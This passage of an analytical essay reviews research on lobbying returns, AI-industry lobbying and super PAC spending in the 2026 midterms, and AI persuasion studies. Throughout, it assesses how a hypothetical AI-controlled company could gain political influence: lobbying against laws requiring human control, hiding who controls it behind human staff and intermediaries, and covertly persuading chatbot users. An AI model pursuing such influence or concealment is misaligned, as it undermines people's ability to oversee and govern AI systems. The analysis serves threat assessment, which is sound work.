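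In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) studied every US firm with publicly available financial statements. Firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of pre-tax profit) in the next. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1 per cent increase in spending went with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This relationship could not hold for much larger increases, because a 10 per cent increase would then go with a rate roughly 5 to 16 points lower.

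A simpler analysis, Sunlight Foundation's *Lobby more, pay less in taxes* (2012), produced a far smaller number. It examined 200 companies and estimated that each additional $1 million of lobbying between 2007 and 2009 lowered a company's 2010 tax rate by 0.07 percentage points. That would have saved a company with $1 billion in profit $700,000 that year, less than the lobbying cost, and a company with $10 billion in profit $7 million. By this estimate, lobbying for a lower tax rate pays off only for very large companies, unless the lower rate lasts for years.

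In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang estimated how much lobbying changes a bill's chances of becoming law. Kang collected data on federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then built a model in which supporters and opponents of each policy choose how much to spend. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on the probability that a policy became law, but the average return on lobbying spending was still over 130 per cent.

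Lobbying that has a small effect can still be profitable when the stakes are large. Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million, and $1 million of lobbying lowers the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The lobbying is worth $2.5 million on average, even though it will almost certainly not change the outcome. An AI-controlled LLC with $10 million can lose no more than it owns, so the same lobbying would be worth only $50,000 to it. An AI that valued its own survival above money might spend the $1 million anyway, but this would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

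### How selection inflates the estimates

Companies lobby when they expect to gain from it, so comparing them with companies that don't lobby can exaggerate its effect. Suppose 100 companies would each like a tax break, and ten learn that a committee chair already favours theirs. Those ten hire lobbyists to settle the details and get the break, while the other 90 see no chance and do nothing. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that lobbying works every time, although the ten might have succeeded without it. De Figueiredo and Richter warn that this selection will bias estimated returns upwards if most firms that stay out do so because they expect no return.

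It is hard to measure how much policy lobbying buys, partly because a company may owe its success to something the data leave out, such as a factory in a powerful legislator's district. Lobbying budgets also change little from year to year. If an interest group spends $100,000 on lobbying every year and receives a $1 million contract every year, nobody can tell from those figures whether it would lose the contract if it stopped lobbying.

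Richter and colleagues argue that selection should matter less in their tax study because every company would prefer a lower rate. But companies differ in their opportunities to reduce their taxes. A company with large research costs or foreign profits has more tax rules to dispute, and so more reason to lobby, than a regional grocer.

Selection can also make lobbying look useless. A company may spend the most when it is in trouble and still lose, even though it would have lost more without the lobbyists.

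De Figueiredo and another economist, Brian Silverman, addressed part of the problem by studying universities that lobbied Congress for earmarks, grants that legislators write into spending bills for named recipients. They needed a factor that made some universities lobby more but didn't directly affect earmarks, so they used overhead rates, the charges that universities add to research grants to cover general costs. Universities negotiate these rates with government agencies, so the legislators who award earmarks have no part in them. Lobbying increased the size of a university's earmarks when its legislator sat on an appropriations committee, which controls spending. For other universities, lobbying had no statistically significant effect.

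The result suggests that a lobbyist is most useful where a powerful official already has a reason to help. Every university has campuses, staff and alumni in somebody's district. An online business run by software might have none of these, but it could open an office in a committee chair's district and hire people there. That would give the chair a reason to care about the business, though the employees would also be witnesses to its conduct.

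The small size of the lobbying industry is another reason to doubt the largest estimates. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2003) argues that if political money bought policy as cheaply as critics believe, companies would keep spending until the returns fell to those of an ordinary investment. The article is mainly about campaign contributions, and it concludes that people give largely because they enjoy taking part in politics. Lobbying spending is also small relative to what is at stake. In 2012 interest groups spent $3.5 billion lobbying a federal government that spent about $3.5 trillion, a thousand times as much. Nine in ten public companies had no lobbyists of their own, which is hard to explain if lobbying returned $220 on the dollar.

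Some of that restraint has other explanations. A company may let its competitors pay for a benefit that all of them will share. Officials also have limited time for meetings, so a second million dollars may buy much less than the first. A wealthy AI would face the same limit.

### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

The broadest study of lobbying found that well-funded lobbyists seldom get their way unopposed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed nearly 2,200 advocates on 98 issues, chosen at random from those before Congress between 1999 and 2001, and checked what had happened to each policy up to four years later. According to de Figueiredo and Richter, the two sides of an issue usually had roughly equal resources, because each was a mix of companies, citizen groups and government bodies. Policies were usually very stable, but when they changed,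 they changed substantially.

The effect of lobbying money is hard to see when opposing sides are evenly matched. If each side spends $5 million and the policy stays the same, a researcher will find no link between spending and success, even though either side might have lost if it had spent nothing. An AI-controlled company would learn the value of lobbying only if it faced an opponent that did not lobby, or if it stopped its own lobbying.

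Policy tends to stay the same, which favours whoever likes the current law. A bill normally has to pass committees and floor votes in both the House and the Senate and then be signed by the president. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. An opponent can stop a bill at any stage, for example by persuading a committee chair not to schedule a vote. It would therefore be much easier for a company to keep Congress from requiring human control than to get Congress to recognise AI systems as owners of property.

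For the same reason, a bill's failure is poor evidence that lobbyists killed it. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". But by their count, about 1,300 lobbyists worked on AI each year from 2020 to 2022, before the surge, and Congress did not regulate AI then either. The additional lobbyists may have stopped bills that would otherwise have passed, but we can't tell that from the number of lobbyists.

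The advantage would also pass to the AI-controlled company's opponents if Congress passed a law requiring human control. The company would then have to get the law repealed through the same committees and votes that had protected the company before.

### What connections are worth

Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies "want to have friends in Washington who will listen". *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), estimates what such connections are worth to lobbyists. It tracks the revenue of contract lobbyists who had been congressional staff, using data from 22 periods, and compares each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician they had worked for retired or lost an election. According to de Figueiredo and Richter's account of the study, lobbyists lost about 23 per cent of their revenue when the senator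 they had worked for left office.

After losing the politician, the lobbyist still knew as much about tax or energy law as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. The 23 per cent figure covers the loss of only one politician. Most of these lobbyists presumably had other contacts still in office, so connections as a whole may account for well over that share of their earnings.

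In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) tested whether clients pay lobbyists mainly for connections or for expertise. When a politician moved to a committee with different business, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up the new subject, whereas lobbyists paid mainly for expertise should keep working on the same one. Specialists had better access than others to politicians of the opposing party, but connections brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did.

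Connections to a politician lose value when that politician loses power. Seema Jayachandran (2006) studied the day in May 2001 when Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave Democrats control of the Senate. Share prices fell, relative to what the market would have predicted, at companies whose large donations had favoured the Republicans. The study covered donations, not lobbying, but a company that hired lobbyists close to one party's leaders would run the same risk and would have to pay for new contacts after every such change.

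### What the AI industry spends

AI companies have built up their lobbying quickly. Anthropic first lobbied the federal government in March 2024, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios. Issue One's analysis of federal filings found that 11 of the largest technology, social media and AI companies, together with their leading trade associations, spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026, 10 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The table shows what six of the companies reported for the second quarter.

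| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in that quarter, or about two for every three members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. Thirty-one of the lobbyists worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

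Spending rose again in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO's second-quarter total for these three companies is higher than Issue One's, so the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend.

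Many other companies lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found 3,570 lobbyists whose 2025 House filings mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022, though most presumably worked on other subjects too. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the hiring. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

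A moderately successful AI-controlled company could match OpenAI's lobbying budget of $1.2 million a quarter, which many mid-sized businesses could afford. It would have more trouble matching the other advantages that AI developers have in meetings with policymakers, including their technical knowledge, their importance to the economy and the fame of their chief executives.

Nvidia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of lobbying from a company's other sources of influence. Its annual lobbying budget grew from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The Trump administration then allowed it to sell advanced AI chips to China, and legislators dropped provisions from a defence bill that would have limited such sales. If lobbying caused these decisions, it was very cheap. But Nvidia is also the world's most valuable company, and its chief executive,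 Jensen Huang, sits on a White House advisory council on AI. A little-known LLC with the same lobbying budget would have had neither advantage.

The spending has not freed the industry from political pressure, either. POGO links the increase in spending to criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them aimed at reducing its harms, and the Federal Trade Commission recently sent civil subpoenas to AI companies. The companies also disagree, with some favouring more oversight, so part of their spending cancels out.

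### Which parts of the work could an AI do?

In an early test of AI lobbying, John Nay of Stanford's centre for legal informatics gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model the summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its own business (*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, 2023). The model had to decide whether the bill was relevant to the company, explain why and state its confidence. It judged relevance correctly in 75.1 per cent of 485 pairings of bills and companies. A program that always answered "not relevant" would have scored 70.9 per cent, and the previous version of the model scored 52.2 per cent.

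Nay then asked the model to write to the sponsor of each relevant bill. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill to let the government's Medicare programme negotiate drug prices. The letter was warmly supportive of the bill, which might well have reduced the company's income. Nay added instructions that the company wanted higher profits and should present its requests as serving broader aims. The second letter still praised the bill, but included a request that negotiators take the cost of research and development into account.

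Both models are long obsolete, and the test is now mainly of historical interest. Newer models make the same kinds of errors far less often. AI now routinely sorts thousands of bills and drafts a competent letter about each. The super PAC StarkFreedom is relying on this ability in its plans to use AI for research and legal drafting.

Officials have trouble recognising machine-written text, even from old models. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People who later tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what the comments were so that it could discard them.

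Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Legislators were only slightly less likely to reply to the GPT-3 emails. Also in 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written the text.

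Getting a reply is much easier than changing a vote, and the emails in the experiment appeared to come from constituents. A company would have to invent voters to use the same method. Agencies are supposed to weigh the substance of comments rather than count them, so a thousand copies of one argument should carry little more weight than the first. An AI would gain more from a single comment with original data and a sound legal argument, which used to require expensive experts.

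AI could also help choose whom to approach. Sanders and Schneier (2021), in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, describe how a model might represent politics as a network of relationships between legislators, lobbyists and constituents. A model trained on past votes could estimate which legislators were open to persuasion on an issue. It could also look for someone approachable who was in touch with a legislator who was hard to approach. An outsider could then apply pressure through that person without contacting the legislator or revealing who was behind it, which would suit a company that wanted to hide who controlled it.

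Sanders and Schneier were trying to define the threat so that others could prepare for it, and had not built such a system themselves. Votes are public and make good training data, but the relationships are harder to observe. De Figueiredo and Richter note that American lobbyists do not have to report which legislators they contacted. Much of what experienced lobbyists know about who trusts whom has also never been written down, though an AI could get some of that knowledge by hiring them.

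Trust would be the hardest part of a lobbyist's service for an AI to supply. A former aide can telephone a senator's chief of staff because the two worked together for years, and each expects to need the other again. An AI can write to the same office, but it has no shared history with the staff and would need a human representative to attend a meeting in person. The 23 per cent fall in lobbyists' revenue is a rough measure of how much clients will pay for one such relationship when they could get the same expertise elsewhere.

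An AI might still earn some access by drafting at low cost. If lobbying works partly as a subsidy to friendly legislators, an AI that produced excellent research overnight could become useful to an office with few staff, particularly in a state legislature. But everyone else can use AI in the same way. Nay hopes that it will make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and ordinary citizens. If it does, officials will receive many more well-argued letters but will have no more time to read them, and a personal recommendation may become more valuable.

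An AI-controlled company would probably hire human lobbyists to gain access to politicians. Alexander Hirsch, Karam Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, argue that politicians trust a lobbyist who brings them only worthwhile clients. A lobbyist who introduced a company secretly run by an AI could lose that trust and much of their business, so lobbyists have a reason to ask who is behind a new client.

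Lobbying firms may not check new clients carefully, because they also earn money by accepting them. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. An AI-controlled company would not stand out among them, especially if it sent a human employee to the first meeting. That employee could sincerely describe the company's business and its objections to a bill without knowing that an AI had decided on both.

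## What does unlimited election spending buy?

A company that cannot get a politician's attention through lobbyists can spend money on the politician's next election, and the law lets it give any amount to a super PAC. The money might win votes for a friendly candidate, get the company meetings with whoever wins, or frighten other politicians out of opposing it. Researchers have found that campaign advertising and outreach change very few votes in general elections, though they seem to change more in primaries and referendums. In one experiment, congressional offices gave donors more meetings with senior officials. The evidence that spending frightens politicians is mostly anecdotal. The cryptocurrency and AI industries both tried to frighten politicians this way, and their super PACs lost most of the competitive races they entered in November 2026.

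### Winning votes

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on real US campaigns, including nine of their own. In most of these experiments, a campaign mailed, phoned or visited a randomly chosen group of voters and left the others alone, so any later difference in how the two groups voted should be due to the campaign.

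In the last two months before a general election, the average effect of campaign contact was close to zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most. A campaign that reached 300,000 voters in a House district would win over about 375 of them at the lower rate and 1,700 at the higher. Their explanation is that party labels settle most people's choice, and that by autumn voters have already learned what they want to know from the news.

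Advertising months before an election sometimes raises support for a candidate at first. In one television experiment, support rose by 5.4 percentage points immediately, but researchers found no effect when they measured again later. Campaigns also persuaded some voters when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to them. An AI that could survey voters and test messages cheaply might find such voters more often, but these experiments predate modern language models and did not test this.

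Campaigns seem to have more influence in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Contact from campaigns moved the vote on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (uncertainty range 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and has a much wider range (−1.4 to 10.4). Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in both kinds of election as clear, which seems too confident for the primaries.

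An AI-controlled company could use these findings to decide where to spend. Suppose a state held a referendum on whether every company must have a human in charge. Few voters would have a settled opinion, and neither answer would be labeled Democratic or Republican on the ballot. The company's money would probably change more votes there than the same amount spent on a Senate race in October.

Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, while super PACs mainly buy advertisements. Only two of the estimates from the last two months of a general election were for television advertisements, and two more were for online ones. The experiments also compared individual voters or neighbourhoods within one campaign, so they can't show what happens when a whole state removes its limits on outside money.

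*After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) studied that larger change. Before 2010, only some states restricted independent election spending, and the *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* rulings forced those states to change their rules. The study uses difference-in-differences, comparing how election results changed in those states with how they changed in the rest. Republican candidates did better where the restrictions ended, and the legislatures there became more conservative.

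The method assumes that the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without the court rulings. Republicans did very well across the country in 2010, and if the formerly restrictive states swung further toward them for some unrelated reason, the method would wrongly count the extra swing as an effect of outside spending.

State policy changed too. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United*, a summary of academic research by a progressive think tank, legislators in the states that lost their restrictions cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 per cent and made it harder to sue businesses. A cut of that size would reduce a 7 per cent tax rate to between 6.4 and 6.7 per cent. Policies of less interest to business, such as gun control, did not change, which makes it less likely that these states had simply become more conservative overall.

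These findings are compatible with the near-zero effects in Kalla and Broockman's experiments. State legislative races get little news coverage, so an advertisement may be the first thing a voter hears about a candidate. The state studies also measure the combined effect of many companies and wealthy donors over several elections. A single company would account for only a small part of that effect, unless it was very rich or wanted something that no other company cared about.

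### Getting meetings

Donors often meet the politicians they support, but that could be because they already agree with each other. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that tested whether donations themselves lead to meetings. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. These were the offices of every House member of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

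All the offices received almost the same email. It described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127. The email did not say which politicians the donors had given money to.

The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in eight of the offices that knew about the donations (12.5 per cent) and in three of the others (2.4 per cent). The chance of getting any meeting was similar, at 48 and 43 per cent, so knowing about the donations mainly affected whom the offices sent. A gap this large in senior meetings would rarely occur by chance, but there were so few of them that the size of the effect is uncertain.

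The experiment does not show that the meetings changed policy. Nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. The visitors were also voters in the district, whereas an AI-controlled company cannot vote. Federal law also bars the company from giving to candidates, so its money would have to reach a super PAC that the legislator knew about. A legislator might still return the company's call after a large enough donation, to attract the next one or to keep it from going to an opponent.

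In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. The law requires officials to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can decline any meeting, so donors may have more of an advantage where officials can choose whether to respond.

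If access led to valuable favours, companies should gain when a candidate they supported takes office. *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies whose candidate narrowly won with companies whose candidate narrowly lost. Luck largely decides a very close race, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The study found no evidence that a win raised a company's value, and could rule out an average increase of more than 0.3 per cent.

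The study rules out enormous favours, but a contribution could still bring a good return within that limit. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.3 per cent is $30 million, while a corporate PAC may give a candidate only $10,000 across a primary and a general election. The study also looks at contributions to candidates, not spending by super PACs, which can spend a thousand times as much on one race.

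### Making politicians afraid

A super PAC may influence politicians without spending anything. Suppose it has $50 million and spends $10 million on each candidate it attacks. It can afford only five attacks, but every legislator considering a vote against its wishes has to wonder whether they will be one of the five. Kalla and Broockman warn that researchers who study only the money groups spend will miss the influence of this threat, much as police would underestimate the role of guns in robbery if they counted only the guns robbers fired.

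The crypto industry tried this strategy in 2024 through Fairshake, a network of super PACs that wanted lighter regulation of cryptocurrency. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with political consultants, reports that Fairshake raised $260 million. AIPAC, a pro-Israel group that had long been the most feared single-issue spender, raised $87 million that year. Fairshake gave money to likely winners in both parties and attacked a few prominent critics.

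One of those critics was Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who was running for the Senate. Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against her in the primary. The ads accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. Porter finished third. Later that year Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, another critic, lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

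Fairshake may not have ended either career. Porter might have lost anyway, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won by 11 points on the same day. But a threat works if politicians believe it. In May 2024 the House passed a bill the crypto industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Some members may have voted for it because they feared Fairshake, though members may also have agreed with the bill or wanted Fairshake's support.

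Politicians will change their behaviour only if they know what they would be punished for. Voters did not need to know why Fairshake opposed Porter, but its spending could only deter other members of Congress if they knew the reason. An AI-controlled company would therefore find it hard to frighten legislators in secret. It could give money to a super PAC that already had a reputation and a suitable agenda, such as opposition to new business regulation. But the super PAC would then choose the targets, and might not pick the legislators the company most wanted to influence.

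### What the AI super PACs spent in 2026

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake's approach. It wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state AI laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Bellingcat, reports that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its affiliated nonprofit has received $40 million from Anthropic.

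The two networks have more in common than their advertising war suggests. Both support some guardrails and both want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article reposted on Rep. Lieu's website. Each also has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). This was a record for the industry, but it came to less than 1 per cent of spending on political advertising, which Koltai reports passed $11 billion shortly before election day.

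The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. Among the more than 300 online video campaigns Koltai examined, one told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. Public First's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Gober whose closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China".

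These advertisements could help a candidate win and make the candidate grateful, but they could not make voters like AI. That approach may have been sensible, because more than 75 per cent of respondents in a September CNN poll had fears or concerns about AI's growth (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). An AI-controlled company could use the same method, and voters would learn nothing about what it wanted.

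### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent most of their money in primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of election filings, puts their primary spending at $50.7 million. More than 40 per cent of that went into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan.

The main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety legislation. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

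Leading the Future defeated Bores, its most prominent opponent, but gained little in policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group supports AI regulation, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation. Public First's $15 million could explain Bores's rise equally well.

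Before the vote, Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, predicted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the result would matter mainly as a warning. She said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but the winning side could use the result to influence other candidates. The result was an ambiguous warning to candidates thinking of supporting AI regulation, because the industry's target lost but the winner supported the same legislation.

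A clearer result that week came in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, criticised AI super PACs throughout his state Senate campaign and won. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Results in November

The AI super PACs became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to WIRED reporting relayed in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

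The table shows what the AI groups spent in six contests. The Colorado figure comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the others come from Sataua. The groups spent some of the money on advertising in the primaries.

| Contest | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (Democratic primary) | About $15 million for Alex Bores, over $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
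| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In the New York and Florida races, the two networks opposed each other, and the candidate with more AI money lost both times. White counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money and a winner had been called by the morning after the election. The candidates these groups favoured lost nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side, though most of this was crypto money.

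In South Carolina, AI money became a campaign issue. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

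The backlash does not explain all the defeats. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and most of the losing candidates in White's list were Republicans. The Republican senator Roger Marshall lost in Kansas, where AI groups had spent $81,000, far too little to have had much effect on a statewide race either way. Andrews might have beaten Graham even without the nickname.

### Why win rates mislead

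Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026 (about 92 per cent). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to helping candidates who lost.

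A super PAC can inflate its win rate by backing candidates in safe races. Suppose it spends $50,000 on each of 90 candidates who are certain to win and $60 million on one close race, which it loses. Its win rate is 99 per cent, but 93 per cent of its money went to the race it lost. The same problem affects Fairshake's claimed win rate of 91 per cent in 2024. White reports that the Coinbase-linked group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates that year, 27 of whom had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning.

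Spending on a safe candidate may still be worthwhile. A committee chair who wins by 30 points will write laws next year, and may remember who helped. White thinks the super PACs support such candidates partly to reward loyalty. That spending is an attempt to gain access, so it should be judged by whether the donors got meetings or favourable bills. The candidates' victories don't show that it worked, since they would have won anyway.

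Crypto money did better in primaries than in general elections. According to White, crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64 per cent, supported the winning side. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) describes one Texas race in which the super PACs spent nearly $5 million to replace a long-serving Democrat, Al Green, with another Democrat, Christian Menefee. Menefee won. Fairshake backed the winner in only one of four competitive general election races. This pattern fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion is easier without party labels, though the super PACs may also have been better at picking winners in primaries.

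Losses can mislead too, because super PACs, like companies that lobby, often spend the most when they are already likely to lose. For example, the crypto industry opposed Sherrod Brown in 2024, when he lost, and in 2026, when he won despite the $64 million it spent against him. The Democrats had a much better year in 2026, which may explain the difference. Nobody can tell whether the $64 million lost Brown many votes or none, because nobody can observe the same election without the advertising.

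Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that other wealthy spenders also did badly: Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. These cases suggest that about $50 million cannot rescue a candidate in a bad year for their party, but they do not rule out an effect of one or two points, which would decide a very close race.

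The elections probably hurt the super PACs' ability to frighten politicians more than their ability to win votes, which was always limited. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future can still spend its remaining $20 million in the next election. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so nobody yet knows how its members will vote on AI. A useful test would compare legislators in competitive primaries, who have the most to fear from a super PAC, with similar legislators who face no serious challenger.

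### Could an AI persuade voters itself?

An AI-controlled company might not need to buy much advertising if its AI could persuade voters in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes in survey answers.

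*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions without telling them it was trying to. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, the chatbot argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade people.

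The larger effect would be hard to reproduce in an election. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts to argue about politics. A company could avoid that problem by hiding the persuasion inside a product people already use, but the hidden version had a much smaller effect. This may be because the chatbot argued only when the subject came up, so many users may have heard little of its case.

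People can also change their minds about an economic policy without changing their vote, since they may have weak views on a tax or a tariff and strong loyalty to a party. In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassers talked to voters face to face in the last two months of the 2016 campaign and changed almost no votes. An AI three times as persuasive as those canvassers would still change very few. Opponents could use AI as well, and voters who heard both sides might end up where they started.

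Even a 21-point change might not last until election day. The television advertisements that moved support by 5.4 points had no measurable effect later, and the effect of a conversation could fade too. An AI could talk to each voter again just before the vote at little cost, but Kalla and Broockman found that voters in general elections are hardest to persuade at that point.

AI persuasion is more likely to matter in a referendum or a primary, where voters have no party label to rely on. Suppose a company's chatbot had ten million American users and covertly argued against a proposal to require human control of companies. If the 1-point effect from the experiment held, about 100,000 people would change their minds, at almost no cost beyond running the chatbot. But the company would first need a product that ten million people wanted to use, and any user who noticed the pattern could publish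 the conversations.

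## How does company money reach politics without its source being named?

A super PAC must name its donors, but only those who gave it money directly. If a donor is a nonprofit, there is usually no public record of where the nonprofit got the money. The original source also goes unnamed when a trade association pays for an advertisement with its members' dues, or when the donor is an obscure LLC. In other cases, the record appears only after the election. In *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Massoglia (2025) estimates that groups with undisclosed donors put more than $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections, compared with the previous record of $1 billion in 2020.

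### Nonprofits and the limit on election work

A 501(c)(4) group may campaign for or against candidates as long as this is not its primary activity. The same limit applies to trade associations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), but charities may not campaign at all.

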